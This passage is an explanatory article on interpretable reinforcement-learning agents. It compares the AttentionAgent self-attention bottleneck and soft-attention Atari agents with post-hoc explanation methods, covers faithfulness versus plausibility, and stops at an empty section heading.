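# Interpretable agents built with selective attention, compared with post-hoc explanation

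## Agents that see, and two ways to explain what they do

In machine learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and chooses an action. Examples include programs that play video games and software that steers a car from camera images. Most agents that work from images choose their actions with a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose numbers it learns in training. Nobody can tell from those numbers why, for example, a car braked. Researchers have tried two ways around this problem. One is to build the agent with selective attention, so that only a small, visible part of the image reaches the component that chooses the action. The other is to train the agent without that restriction and use a separate method to explain its actions afterwards.

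### A car steered from pixels

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives information about the state of its environment, chooses an action, arrives in a new state and collects a reward, which is a single number (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). Often the agent receives only part of the state, called its observation. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. A policy may give one action for each state, π(s) = a, or a probability for each possible action, π(a|s). Training searches for a policy with the highest expected total reward.

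CarRacing is a simple driving game that researchers use to test agents. In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) gave their agent an observation of 96 by 96 pixels with three colour values each, or 27,648 numbers per frame. The agent responds with three numbers, which control steering, acceleration and braking. The game divides a randomly generated track into n tiles, awards 1000/n points for every tile the car visits and subtracts 0.1 points at every step. An episode ends when the car has visited every tile or when 1,000 steps have passed. Researchers count the game as solved when an agent averages more than 900 points over 100 consecutive test episodes. A car that visits every tile but takes all 1,000 steps falls just short of this threshold, because it earns 1,000 points for tiles and loses 100 for time.

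The reward has no term for kerbs, bends or grass. If the policy uses them, that is because policies that used them scored better in training. It may just as well have learned to use something no driver would think of, and the score alone won't show this.

Reading a network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one value inside it affects another, reveals very little about how an agent makes decisions. For comparison with their own agent, Tang and colleagues included one that learned with Proximal Policy Optimization, a popular training algorithm. That agent averaged 865 points and has 445,955 weights, which would take about five days to read at one per second. No single weight stands for "road edge". Each one affects the steering only in combination with thousands of others, and the combination that matters changes with the picture. AttentionAgent, the selective agent that Tang and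 colleagues built, has only 3,667 weights, which would take about an hour to read, but its individual weights are no more meaningful.

### Inattentional blindness

AttentionAgent was inspired by selective attention, a concept from psychology that means processing a few parts of the input and ignoring the rest. In people, selective attention can cause inattentional blindness, where someone whose attention is occupied fails to notice something in plain sight.

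*Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999) summarises a simple task that the psychologists Arien Mack and Irvin Rock used to study it. People briefly saw a large cross and judged which of its two arms was longer. On the fourth trial, an unexpected object appeared with the cross. When people's eyes were on the cross and the object was slightly to the side, about 25% missed the object. When the two swapped places, so that the object appeared exactly where their eyes were pointing, about 75% missed it. Where the eyes point is evidently a poor guide to what a person takes in. People usually noticed their own name, but tended to miss it if one letter was wrong.

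Simons and Chabris tested whether this held for longer and more natural scenes. They filmed two teams of three players, one in white shirts and one in black, passing basketballs in front of a bank of lifts. Each video lasted 75 seconds. After 44 to 48 seconds, a woman with an open umbrella or a woman in a gorilla suit walked through the game, staying in view for five seconds. Viewers counted one team's passes. Half had the easy task of counting the total, and half had the hard task of counting bounced and thrown passes separately. Half the videos showed everyone as solid bodies, and half used superimposed, partly transparent footage, as earlier experiments had. The combinations of team, figure, task and video style made sixteen conditions. They tested 228 people and kept the data of 192, twelve per condition.

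Overall, 46% of viewers failed to notice the unexpected event. The gorilla was noticed by 44% and the umbrella by 65%. The scene most people remember, in which the gorilla stops, faces the camera and thumps its chest, was an extra condition with only twelve viewers, half of whom noticed the gorilla. Of the viewers given the harder counting task, 45% noticed the unexpected event, compared with 64% of those given the easier one. Noticing also depended on what people had set themselves to look for, which is perhaps the most interesting result for anyone who wants to build a filter. The gorilla was black, and 58% of the people following the black team noticed it, compared with 27% of those following the white team.

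Tang and Ha (2020), in *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed to imitate this selective attention. They reasoned that limiting the input might help an agent, since details that never reach the decision cannot confuse it, and that a person could inspect what did get through. Their AttentionAgent cuts each frame into 529 small squares and passes only the positions of ten to the part that chooses an action.

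The analogy is loose in at least one respect, because people can still register some of what they report not noticing. In the first experiment of *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, people who had just denied seeing anything unusual had to say whether an extra line had appeared on the left or the right, and 63.6% were right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. AttentionAgent's selection is stricter, because the driving component receives nothing from the squares that are not selected.

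An agent's selective attention, like a person's, can also miss unexpected things that matter. Overlooking the gorilla does no harm to someone counting passes, but Simons and Chabris also mention a flight-simulator study in which pilots read their instruments from a display projected onto the windshield, and some of them failed to notice another plane blocking the runway. Knowing to expect one surprise doesn't stop people from missing others. In a 2010 sequel to the gorilla video, which Simons recounts in Smithsonian Magazine's *But Did You See the Gorilla*, viewers who were watching for the gorilla overlooked other unexpected events.

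### Built to be readable, or explained afterwards

*TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) uses the example of a self-driving car that brakes suddenly to show why explanations matter. The cause may have been an animal on the road or a faulty sensor, and the engineer's next step would be completely different in each case. The paper divides the available methods by when the explanation arises. Intrinsically interpretable agents have a structure that a person can follow, such as a policy in the form of a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions ending in an action. Post-hoc explanation applies a second method to a finished agent, usually an opaque network. A common example is a saliency map, which marks the regions of an image to which the output seems most sensitive.

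Both approaches are common. Among more than 250 papers, Saulières lists 54 that learn a readable policy and 34 that fit a readable imitation to an opaque one. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) notes that the post-hoc approach is attractive because it can interpret an opaque model without giving up any performance. He also observes that the boundary between the approaches is not absolute, and selective attention illustrates why. AttentionAgent is built so that a person can see which squares it has selected, but it then processes them with a small neural network that is as opaque as other neural networks.

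A model should not be assumed interpretable just because it is described as "intrinsically" so. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), writing about language-processing systems in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone has verified it, and that explanations from such models should face the same tests as post-hoc ones. They give the example of attention mechanisms, which researchers had taken to be inherently interpretable, though later work cast doubt on that.

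### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two standards for testing explanations that are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by imitation learning, which means it copies recordings of a human driver and receives no reward. One version of the network sees an image of the windshield and the dashboard, and another sees the same image with the dashboard masked. Both reproduce the recorded driving with little error, but only the version with the masked dashboard drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes, and the network that can see it has learned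 to brake when the light is on. The light is a shortcut, a cue that works in training but is not what the task is about.

The car is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues measured the same effect in games. In Pong, they printed the previous action on the screen as a small number. Networks trained with that number predicted the expert's moves better than networks trained on the plain screen, but they played worse.

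A second model could be trained to explain the brake-light network's behavior, using what human drivers say about their own braking. If the car brakes with its brake light on while a pedestrian is crossing, this model might write that the car is braking because of the pedestrian. A passenger would accept that explanation, but it is false, because the pedestrian played no part in the network's output. The faithful explanation is that the car is braking because its brake light is on, which sounds like a mistake but is what the engineer needs to know. Lipton discusses a similar system by Krening and colleagues, in which one model learns to play a game by reinforcement learning and a second, trained on human players' explanations, describes the first model's strategy. He points out that these descriptions may not reflect the agent's actual decisions, however plausible they look.

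Asking people whether an explanation seems right therefore cannot measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg even rule out testing whether people do their jobs better with the explanation than without it. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the reasons for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their results would improve, even though every highlight was arbitrary. The example is extreme, but the logic seems sound. Usefulness is still worth measuring, but it should not be reported as faithfulness.

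How to measure faithfulness is less settled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls it an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe the decision process and must rely on indirect tests, whose results vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since an explanation shorter than the process must leave something out. They would rather assess degrees of faithfulness for particular models and kinds of input.

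A third standard, simulatability, has a strict sense and a looser one. In the strict sense, defined in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a model is simulatable if a person can inspect all of it at once and work out its output for a given input. By this standard, size matters more than the type of model. Lipton remarks that a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. In the looser sense, which applies to any explanation, simulatability is how well a person who has the explanation can predict what the model will do. Researchers usually test this by showing people the input and the explanation, but not the model, and having them predict the output.

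The choice of test scenes matters. Someone who believed the pedestrian explanation would correctly predict what the brake-light car does in most of the recorded frames, because pedestrians, braking and the light tend to occur together. They would be wrong in the frame where a pedestrian has just stepped out and the light is still dark.

### Four questions about an agent

"Why did the car do that?" combines several questions, and an explanation may answer one of them well without answering the others.

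- Where does the agent look?
- What does it recognise there?
- How does it turn that into an action?
- What would it do if the scene changed?

"Looking" is shorthand, since the agent has no gaze. The first question is which parts of the image affect the action. For example, when the car in CarRacing is coming up to a left-hand bend, a bottleneck or a saliency map can answer this question by marking one small square at the edge of the road.

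The picture does not show what the agent has picked up in the marked square. The square might matter because it contains a red and white kerb marker, because grey meets green there, or merely because it is brighter than its neighbours. A person who sees a kerb there will tend to assume that the agent has registered one too, but the picture does not support that assumption.

The third question is about the policy itself. One policy might steer to keep the road edge at a fixed distance, while another might brake whenever an edge appears high in the frame. Both could produce the same marked square on the same frame, but they would drive quite differently a second later.

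The fourth question concerns counterfactual explanation, which Saulières defines as identifying the part of the input that would have to change for the output to change. He notes that such methods are under-represented in work on reinforcement learning. This is a little odd, because the fourth question is the only one of the four that an experimenter can answer by testing the agent directly, without examining the inside of the network. The experimenter can turn the grass brown, remove the kerb markers, or switch on the brake light on an empty road, and see what the car does. These tests cover only the scenes that somebody thought to try, whereas a complete and correct answer to the third question would also answer the fourth for every possible scene.

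## How a self-attention bottleneck selects what an agent uses

In each frame, AttentionAgent ranks 529 square patches and passes the positions of the top ten to the controller, which outputs the action. This selection forms an attention bottleneck. Tang and colleagues based the ranking on self-attention, which compares every element of an input with every other element. Self-attention is best known from the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models.

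### Cutting the image into patches

The agent first resizes each frame to 96 by 96 pixels and divides every colour value by 255, so that all values lie between 0 and 1. It then slides a window of 7 by 7 pixels across the image in steps of 4 pixels and copies the patch under it at each stop. Neighbouring patches overlap by 3 pixels. The window makes ⌊(96 − 7)/4⌋ + 1 = 23 stops along each side of the image, where the brackets mean rounding down, so there are 23 × 23 = 529 patches.

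Each patch has 7 × 7 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 147 numbers. The 529 patches form the rows of a table X with 147 columns. Self-attention compares every patch with every patch, which takes 529 × 529 = 279,841 comparisons per frame. Using single pixels instead would take about 85 million, because a 96 by 96 image has 9,216 pixels.

### Keys, queries and votes

The agent first condenses each patch. It multiplies the patch's 147 numbers by a learned table of weights, W_k, to get four numbers called the patch's key. A second learned table, W_q, produces another four numbers, called its query. To compare patch i with patch j, the agent multiplies each number in patch i's key by the matching number in patch j's query and adds the four products. Tang and colleagues describe this sum, after some rescaling, as patch i's vote for patch j.

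All the votes together form the attention matrix A:

A = softmax((XW_k)(XW_q)ᵀ / √d_in)

XW_k holds all the keys and XW_q all the queries. The ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of the query table so that the multiplication pairs every key with every query. Each patch contains d_in = 147 numbers, and dividing by the square root of d_in (about 12.1) stops the sums from growing large merely because a patch is long. Softmax then replaces every number x in a row with e^x and divides the results by their total, which turns the row into positive fractions that add up to 1.

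Each patch therefore has one vote, which it splits among all 529 patches, including itself. Row i shows how patch i splits its vote, and the sum of column j is the total that patch j receives. With 529 votes for 529 patches, the average total is 1. The agent keeps the K patches with the highest totals, where K is 10.

A standard transformer also has a third learned table that gives every element a "value". It outputs an average of these values weighted by A, so every element contributes at least a little. AttentionAgent does not use values and only adds up the columns of A.

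AttentionAgent also lacks positional encoding, the extra numbers that mark each element's position in a transformer's input. Two patches with identical pixels therefore get the same total wherever they are on the screen. Finally, transformers usually have multiple heads, which are attention calculations that run in parallel, each with its own keys and queries. AttentionAgent has one head, so a single ranking has to cover everything that matters in the frame.

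A smaller difference is the scaling. The usual formula, given for comparison in *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (Pinto, 2025), divides by the square root of the key's length, which here would be √4 = 2. Dividing by 12.1 instead makes the votes more even at first, though training can compensate by making the weights larger.

### An example with four patches

Suppose an image has only four patches and K is 2. For patch 1, the scaled sums with the four queries are 0, 1.10, 1.61 and 0. Raising e to these powers gives about 1, 3, 5 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 10, splits patch 1's vote into 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1. The other three rows are calculated the same way.

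| | for patch 1 | for patch 2 | for patch 3 | for patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of patch 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Vote of patch 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Vote of patch 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Vote of patch 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **0.5** | **1.2** | **1.9** | **0.4** |

Patch 3 comes first and patch 2 second. The controller receives their positions, in that order, and nothing about patches 1 and 4.

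Patches 1 and 4 still affected the result because their votes counted toward the totals. Suppose something changed in patch 4 so that its vote became 0.8, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.05, while the other rows stayed the same. The totals would then be 1.2, 0.95, 1.5 and 0.35, and patch 1 would replace patch 2. The content of an unselected patch can therefore influence the action even though the controller receives nothing from that patch, since the selection depends on all of them.

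Hard attention passes on some parts of its input and drops the rest, while soft attention passes on every part, some much more strongly than others. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also separates designs by where in the network attention acts. Many agents use attention to reweight feature maps computed by earlier layers, while AttentionAgent applies it directly to the raw patches. AttentionAgent's selection is easier to inspect because a selected patch is an exact block of 49 pixels, whereas a number in a feature map may mix information from a much larger area.

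### What the controller receives

The controller receives the row and column of the centre of each of the ten selected patches, scaled between 0 and 1. That makes 20 numbers, compared with 27,648 in the image. The controller does not receive the colours inside the patches.

For simplicity, Tang and colleagues have the agent look up each selected patch's position, though they mention other options, such as a histogram of its colours or the output of further network layers centred on it. This choice affects how much a viewer can learn from a picture of the patches, because layers that cover a wide area around each patch would give the agent information from parts of the image that the picture does not mark.

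Tang and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the controller can drive using only positions. They attribute this to the selection and the controller learning together. If the selection learns to pick road edges nearly every time, the controller can treat every position it receives as a road edge. Pinto describes this as an implicit agreement between the two modules, and adds that the ranking could also carry information if one kind of thing always came first and another second.

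The controller is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that carries some numbers over from one frame to the next. It needs this memory because a single frame does not show how things are moving. Other agents take in several frames at once instead, but the designer then has to decide how many, and the right number differs between tasks. AttentionAgent's LSTM has 16 units, and a final layer turns their outputs into the action.

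### Why ordinary training fails

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. Backpropagation calculates how much a tiny change in each weight would improve or worsen the result, and training then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction of improvement. This works only if tiny changes in a weight lead to tiny changes in the output.

Ranking and cutting break that connection. In the four-patch example, a small change in W_k might raise the total of patch 1 from 0.5 to 0.51. Patches 3 and 2 would still rank higher, so the controller would receive the same positions and the calculated effect of the change would be zero. Backpropagation would not show whether patch 1 should rank higher or lower. If patch 1's total kept rising while the others stayed roughly the same, the controller's input would not change until patch 1 overtook patch 2, when patch 1's coordinates would suddenly replace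 patch 2's. The slope that gradient descent needs is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

This makes gradient training awkward but still possible. An earlier Atari-playing agent combined soft and hard attention, but its hard attention relied on random sampling and, as Tang and colleagues note, had to be trained separately. They preferred a method that uses no gradients.

### Training by evolution

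That method is CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It treats the whole agent as a list of numbers and looks for a list that scores well. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, describes a setting in which the scores of the candidates tried so far are the only information available. The method repeats four steps:

1. Draw a set of candidates at random around a current best guess m. Each candidate is m + σz, where σ sets the overall size of the changes and z is a random list drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with covariance matrix C.
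2. Run every candidate and rank them by score.
3. Move m to a weighted average of the better candidates, typically the top half, with the most weight on the best.
4. Adjust σ and C, so that the next candidates vary more in directions that have recently led to improvement.

The covariance matrix C records how far each parameter should vary and which parameters should vary together. This is useful for AttentionAgent, where a change in a key often helps only if a query changes with it. Jumps in the controller's input do not disrupt the search, because CMA-ES compares complete agents by how well they played and does not need gradients.

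The size of the covariance matrix C also makes CMA-ES suited to small agents. With 3,667 parameters, C has about 13 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle. With the 445,955 parameters of the agent trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), it would have about 200 billion. Tang and colleagues say this is why researchers rarely use CMA-ES on problems with visual input.

Training used a population of 256 candidates and a starting σ of 0.1. Both games involve luck, so each candidate's score was its average over 16 episodes in CarRacing, or 5 in DoomTakeCover, a second game in which the agent has to dodge fireballs. One generation of CarRacing therefore takes 4,096 episodes. Pinto gives the length of the original runs as 2,000 generations, which would be about 8 million episodes of driving, so training takes a lot of computation even though the agent is small.

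Pinto reran the training with half the population, half the generations and half the episodes per candidate, or about an eighth of the total episodes. Training still took 97 hours for CarRacing on a machine with a graphics processor, and 85.5 hours for DoomTakeCover. The resulting agents averaged 889 points in CarRacing, just short of the 900 that count as solving it, and 959 in DoomTakeCover. The rerun is a useful check that the design works outside the group that invented it, but with so much less training it cannot confirm or refute the original scores.

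Pinto also found that the search can get stuck. Once the controller has adapted to one way of selecting patches, a candidate that selects differently will usually score worse at first, even if it could eventually lead to better play. CMA-ES may then discard it too early. Pinto suggests using an algorithm that maintains several selection strategies in parallel, but the paper doesn't test this.

The agents in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (2021) reuse AttentionAgent's voting and controller with a different input layer. They were also trained with the evolution strategy CMA-ES, using the same settings, because sorting and cutting rule out ordinary gradient-based training.

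### Where the 3,667 parameters are

Parameters are the numbers learned during training: the weights, and the offsets that a layer adds to its results. The table that produces keys has 147 × 4 = 588 weights and 4 offsets, or 592 parameters. The table that produces queries has the same number. The remaining 2,483 parameters belong to the controller.

Each of the LSTM's 16 units has four sets of weights, and each set covers the 20 incoming coordinates and the 16 outputs from the previous frame. That gives 16 × 4 × 36 = 2,304 weights. With 128 offsets, the LSTM has 2,432 parameters, and the final layer adds 51. Four of the 3,667 parameters, the query offsets, have no effect because they add the same amount to every sum in a row, which softmax cancels.

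For comparison, the world-model agent of David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber has 4,733,485 parameters. It compresses each image into a short code, predicts how the code will change, and uses both the code and the prediction to choose an action. The compression network has 4,348,547 of those parameters, while the controller has only 867, fewer than AttentionAgent's controller. AttentionAgent therefore has fewer parameters overall because of how it reduces the image, not how it chooses actions.

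Tang and colleagues claim that their agent needs at least 1,000 times fewer parameters than existing methods. This is true of the world-model agent, which has about 1,290 times as many, and of two evolved agents with the same architecture. But the PPO agent in their comparison has about 122 times as many.

The agent has few parameters in large part because the LSTM receives the positions of the ten patches instead of their pixels. If the same LSTM received all the pixels in those patches, it would have 1,470 inputs instead of 20, and the controller would need 95,283 parameters, about 26 times as many as the whole agent has.

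### Self-attention as an indirect encoding

Tang and colleagues give a more theoretical account of why so few parameters are enough. Most training methods use direct encoding, finding a value for each weight separately. Indirect encoding searches for a small set of numbers or rules that generates the weights of a much larger network. Researchers call the small set the genotype and the network the phenotype, terms borrowed from biology. One earlier method, HyperNEAT, calculates each connection's weight from the connection's location in the network. Another, Compressed Network Search, stores a large table of weights as a few coefficients, much as a JPEG file stores an image.

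"Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents" claims that self-attention, like HyperNEAT, uses a small genotype to generate a large phenotype. The genotype is the matrices W_k and W_q, with 1,184 parameters including offsets, and the phenotype is the attention matrix A, with 279,841 entries. A larger image would have more patches and a larger attention matrix, but the number of parameters would stay the same. Unlike the weights in HyperNEAT, the entries of A also depend on the input, so the agent generates a new matrix for every frame.

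This compression limits which votes the agent can learn. Comparing the patches directly, without keys and queries, would give XXᵀ, which has large entries where two patches resemble each other and no learnable parameters. With keys and queries (and leaving out the offsets), the formula becomes X(W_kW_qᵀ)Xᵀ. The part in brackets is a 147 by 147 table that determines which combinations of pixels receive votes from which others. Because keys and queries have only four numbers each, this table can express at most four independent patterns of comparison (its rank is at most 4). Tang and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a restricted set of solutions is easier to search and can push the agent towards useful ones.

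The comparison with indirect encoding is reasonable, but it overstates the power of the phenotype, the attention matrix A. In a standard transformer, the entries of A act as weights because the network multiplies its input by them. AttentionAgent skips that step and reduces the matrix to 529 column totals, of which only the ten highest matter. An ordinary convolutional layer also produces many connections from a few parameters, by sliding one small filter over the whole image. Self-attention differs in that its weights change with the input.

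### Scores on the unmodified games

In DoomTakeCover, monsters along one wall of a room throw fireballs, and the agent can move left, move right or stand still. It earns 1 point for every step it survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 over 100 episodes counts as solving the task. The table gives the average scores and standard deviations that Tang and colleagues report over 100 test episodes.

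| Agent | Parameters | CarRacing | DoomTakeCover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score required | | 900 | 750 |
| AttentionAgent | 3,667 | 914 ± 15 | 1125 ± 589 |
| World model | 4,733,485 | 906 ± 21 | 1092 ± 556 |
| Genetic algorithm (GA) | 4,733,485 | 903 ± 73 | not given |
| Deep Innovation Protection (DIP) | 4,733,485 | not given | 824 ± 492 |
| PPO | 445,955 | 865 ± 159 | not given |

GA evolves all parts of the world-model architecture together, and DIP is an extension of it that keeps the population diverse.

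AttentionAgent has the highest average score in both games, but its lead is stronger evidence of an advantage in CarRacing than in DoomTakeCover. In CarRacing, it leads the world model by 8 points, about three times the uncertainty from testing on only 100 episodes. In DoomTakeCover, it leads by 33 points, less than half the corresponding uncertainty, so the two agents are effectively tied. DoomTakeCover scores vary widely, partly because a fireball outside the agent's view can hit it while it is dodging another. These figures don't measure how much the results would differ if the researchers repeated the training from the start.

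The baseline scores also call for some caution. Tang and colleagues used the better of two PPO solutions they found online, neither of which reached 900 points. When they ran the other agents' released code for their tests on modified games, GA averaged 859 points in ordinary CarRacing instead of the reported 903, and the world model averaged 959 in DoomTakeCover instead of the reported 1092.

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020) is about estimating how often a system fails badly when such failures are rare. It tested the released versions of AttentionAgent and the world-model agent on 2 million randomly generated CarRacing tracks each. AttentionAgent averaged 903 ± 49 and the world model 899 ± 46. AttentionAgent still solves the game, but only just, and its scores vary about three times as much as in the original 100 episodes.

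In the same test, AttentionAgent had a slightly better average score than the world model while using a tiny input, but it failed badly more often. It scored 150 points or less in about 25 episodes per million, compared with about 10 per million for the world model. These estimates rest on a few dozen failures at most, but the paper's more efficient sampling method also gave the world model a lower failure rate. The failures tended to occur on tracks where the distance and angle between neighbouring checkpoints changed abruptly.

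### What "directly interpretable in pixel space" means

Tang and colleagues describe AttentionAgent's policies as "directly interpretable in pixel space", meaning in the image itself. The world-model agent acts on a compressed code, which a person has to convert back into a picture to see what it contains. With AttentionAgent, a person only has to draw the ten selected patches on the frame. The published pictures show these patches in white, with a more opaque white for a higher vote total.

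The word "directly" is justified because no second model has to estimate which regions mattered. By design, the marked positions are the only information the controller receives from the current frame. Tang and colleagues judged by eye whether the selections made sense. In CarRacing, most selected patches lie on the edges of the road and shift to the bends before the car turns. In DoomTakeCover, many lie on fireballs and monsters. The team did not measure whether people who see the patches can predict the agent's actions.

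The word "policies" is too strong, because the picture leaves out the LSTM's weights and what it has retained from earlier frames. The same ten patches could lead to a different action if the LSTM's memory were different. In their blog post, Tang and Ha say more modestly that the patches give "a peek into how the agent is making decisions".

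## Soft attention and information limits as other ways to build in selection

AttentionAgent was trained by evolution because it makes a sharp cut between selected and unselected patches. Soft attention has no such cut, so ordinary gradient descent can train the whole agent. But soft attention also excludes nothing completely, so a map of its weights is weaker evidence of what the agent used.

### An agent that queries the screen

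Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built a soft-attention agent for Atari games, old console games that researchers use as a standard test. The agent first passes each frame of 210 by 160 pixels through a "vision core" made of convolutional layers and a ConvLSTM, a convolutional layer with memory. The core outputs a grid of 27 by 20 locations with 128 numbers at each.

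An LSTM acts as the controller. It never receives the grid itself, only four summaries of it, which the agent produces as follows:

1. A small network turns the LSTM's state from the previous step into four queries of 72 numbers each, one for each attention head.
2. The agent splits the 128 numbers at each location into a key of 8 numbers and a value of 120. To both it attaches the same 64 numbers, called the spatial basis, which encode where the location is.
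3. For each query, it multiplies the query's 72 numbers by the matching numbers in a location's key and adds the products. Softmax over all 540 locations turns these sums into weights that add up to 1.
4. It multiplies the numbers in each location's value by that location's weight and adds the results over the whole grid. The total is the query's answer, a list of 184 numbers.

In symbols, with q for the query, K for the keys and V for the values (both including the spatial basis), the weights A and the answer a are:

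A_ij = exp(q · K_ij) / Σ exp(q · K_i′j′)

a = Σ A_ij V_ij

While AttentionAgent computes its queries from the image patches, the agent built by Mott and colleagues computes them from its controller's memory, before the controller has received anything from the current frame. Mott and colleagues call this top-down attention, a psychology term for attention directed by a person's goals, as opposed to bottom-up attention, which is attracted by something in the scene.

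The spatial basis is necessary because summing over the grid destroys all information about position, so shuffling the locations would give the same result. The basis is a fixed set of wave patterns across the grid, such as cos(πui/h)cos(πvj/w), where i and j give the location, h and w are the grid's height and width, and u and v set the frequencies. When a location gets a high weight, its wave values dominate the sum, and the controller can learn to work out the position from them.

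This arrangement also allows two kinds of query. A query with zeros in its 64 spatial numbers selects by appearance, wherever the matching thing is, and the controller can read its position from the answer. A query with zeros in its 8 content numbers selects a place, and the answer describes what is there. To see which kind the agent was using, Mott and colleagues split each location's sum into two parts:

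what_ij = the sum of q × K over the 8 content numbers

where_ij = the sum of q × S over the 64 numbers of the spatial basis S

Mott and colleagues coloured a location red if "what" was larger and blue if "where" was, with full colour once the difference reached log 10, meaning one part raised the weight ten times as much as the other. In the racing game Enduro, one head scanned the horizon with mixed queries and switched to "what" when a car appeared. Another mostly used "where" queries to follow the road just ahead of the player. The split may not be perfectly clean, because convolutional features can themselves contain some information about position, though the researchers expect this to be limited.

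### Scores and strategies

On 57 Atari games, the attention agent had a median score of 407% on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. A large network without attention had a median of 284.5%. But in the published game-by-game table, the attention agent is ahead of that network in 26 games, behind in 26 and level in five, so Mott and colleagues' description of their agent as "competitive" is about right. It scored 546.5% against the network's 8.5% in the submarine game Seaquest, but 12.3% against 5,885% in Chopper Command. A second comparison network, with an LSTM, had a median of 45%, but it seems to have trained badly, since it reached 2% in Pong where the other two reached 118%.

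They also tested whether the top-down queries mattered. One variant used fixed queries that did not depend on the LSTM, and another had no queries and weighted each location by the size of its key. The median score over seven games fell from 541% for the full agent to about 275% for both variants. The paper reports significant drops in six games, although all three agents scored about 275% in Enduro. In Seaquest, the fixed-query variant scored higher than the full agent, at 1,436% compared with 28%.

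Bramlage and Cortese (2020), in *Attention or memory?*, doubt that "top-down" is the right label. Training adjusts the queries and the image features together, for the same reward, so the task shapes both equally. They object to the name more than to the finding that queries that depend on the agent's memory usually help.

Mott and colleagues watched videos of the attention maps and identified strategies that recurred across games. In Ms Pacman and Alien, attention moved along the corridors leading away from the player's character, as if checking them for enemies, and the agent took another path when it found a ghost. They call the other main strategy a trip-wire. In Breakout, attention first spread out around the ball, then narrowed to a spot on its path, and the agent moved the paddle when the ball got there. In Space Invaders, two bright spots moved with the player's ship, one on each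 side, and the ship moved away when a bullet crossed one of them.

These interpretations come from watching videos, but Mott and colleagues also ran an experiment. They pasted a picture of a fish into Seaquest at a time and place where no fish had appeared in training. The agent's attention went to the fish, and the submarine moved toward it and fired. The shot had no effect on the picture, so the submarine turned back and fired again. This is good evidence that the agent reacts to enemies on the screen rather than just replaying memorised timings. It does not test the trip-wire interpretation, because that would require moving a bullet or a ball.

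They also tested how much the controller depends on the low-weight parts of the map. They set every weight below a tenth of the highest to zero, rescaled the others and ran the agent 15 times in each of four games. Its score was 88 ± 11% of the original in Breakout, 89 ± 13% in Ms Pacman, 98 ± 12% in Space Invaders and 116 ± 29% in Seaquest. The agent evidently relies mostly on the high-weight locations, though the uncertainties allow for a loss of a fifth in Breakout and Ms Pacman.

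### An attention layer in a standard network

Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, changed much less. They inserted an attention module into the standard Atari network, between its three convolutional layers and the fully connected layers that follow. The module calculates one weight for each location in the last convolutional grid and multiplies the features there by it. It adds about 9% more parameters. They call this version Sparse. In a second version, Dense, they redesigned the convolutional layers so that each final feature covers a smaller area, which makes the maps sharper. The table gives average scores over five training runs.

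| Game | Standard network | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 866 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 532 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 2,114 |
| Ms Pacman | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,977 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,368 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,549 |

The Sparse network supports the "free lunch" in the title, since it provides maps without noticeably lowering the score. Its apparent gains are less certain. For example, the standard deviation of its score in Space Invaders is 13,230, which is larger than the average.

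The Dense network scored lower than the standard one in five of the six games, but sharp maps may not be the cause. Nikulin and colleagues had to add up the network's features over all locations to fit it into memory, and this discards the features' positions. When they did the same to the Sparse network, its score fell to 3,356 in BeamRider and 1,917 in Enduro. Mott and colleagues preserve positions with their spatial basis, which Nikulin and colleagues mention as a remedy but did not try.

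One possible reason the Sparse maps do not lower the agent's scores is that the network does not have to favour any location and could give them all the same weight. The weights come from the function ln(1 + eˣ), which is always positive, and they do not have to add up to 1. When Nikulin and colleagues made them add up to 1, the average score fell from 5,421 to 3,409 in Ms Pacman and from 2,440 to 1,161 in Seaquest.

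They also compared the maps with recordings of where human players looked. One measure standardises each map and averages its brightness at the points people looked at, so 0 means no better than chance. The Sparse network scored 1.59 in Enduro but 0.51 in Breakout, and no design was best everywhere. The paper concludes that all the models beat chance, but its table gives the Dense network −0.14 in Ms Pacman and −0.23 in Space Invaders, both below chance. Matching where people look makes a map plausible, but an agent could play well by using something else.

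### Why a bright spot does not mark off part of the image

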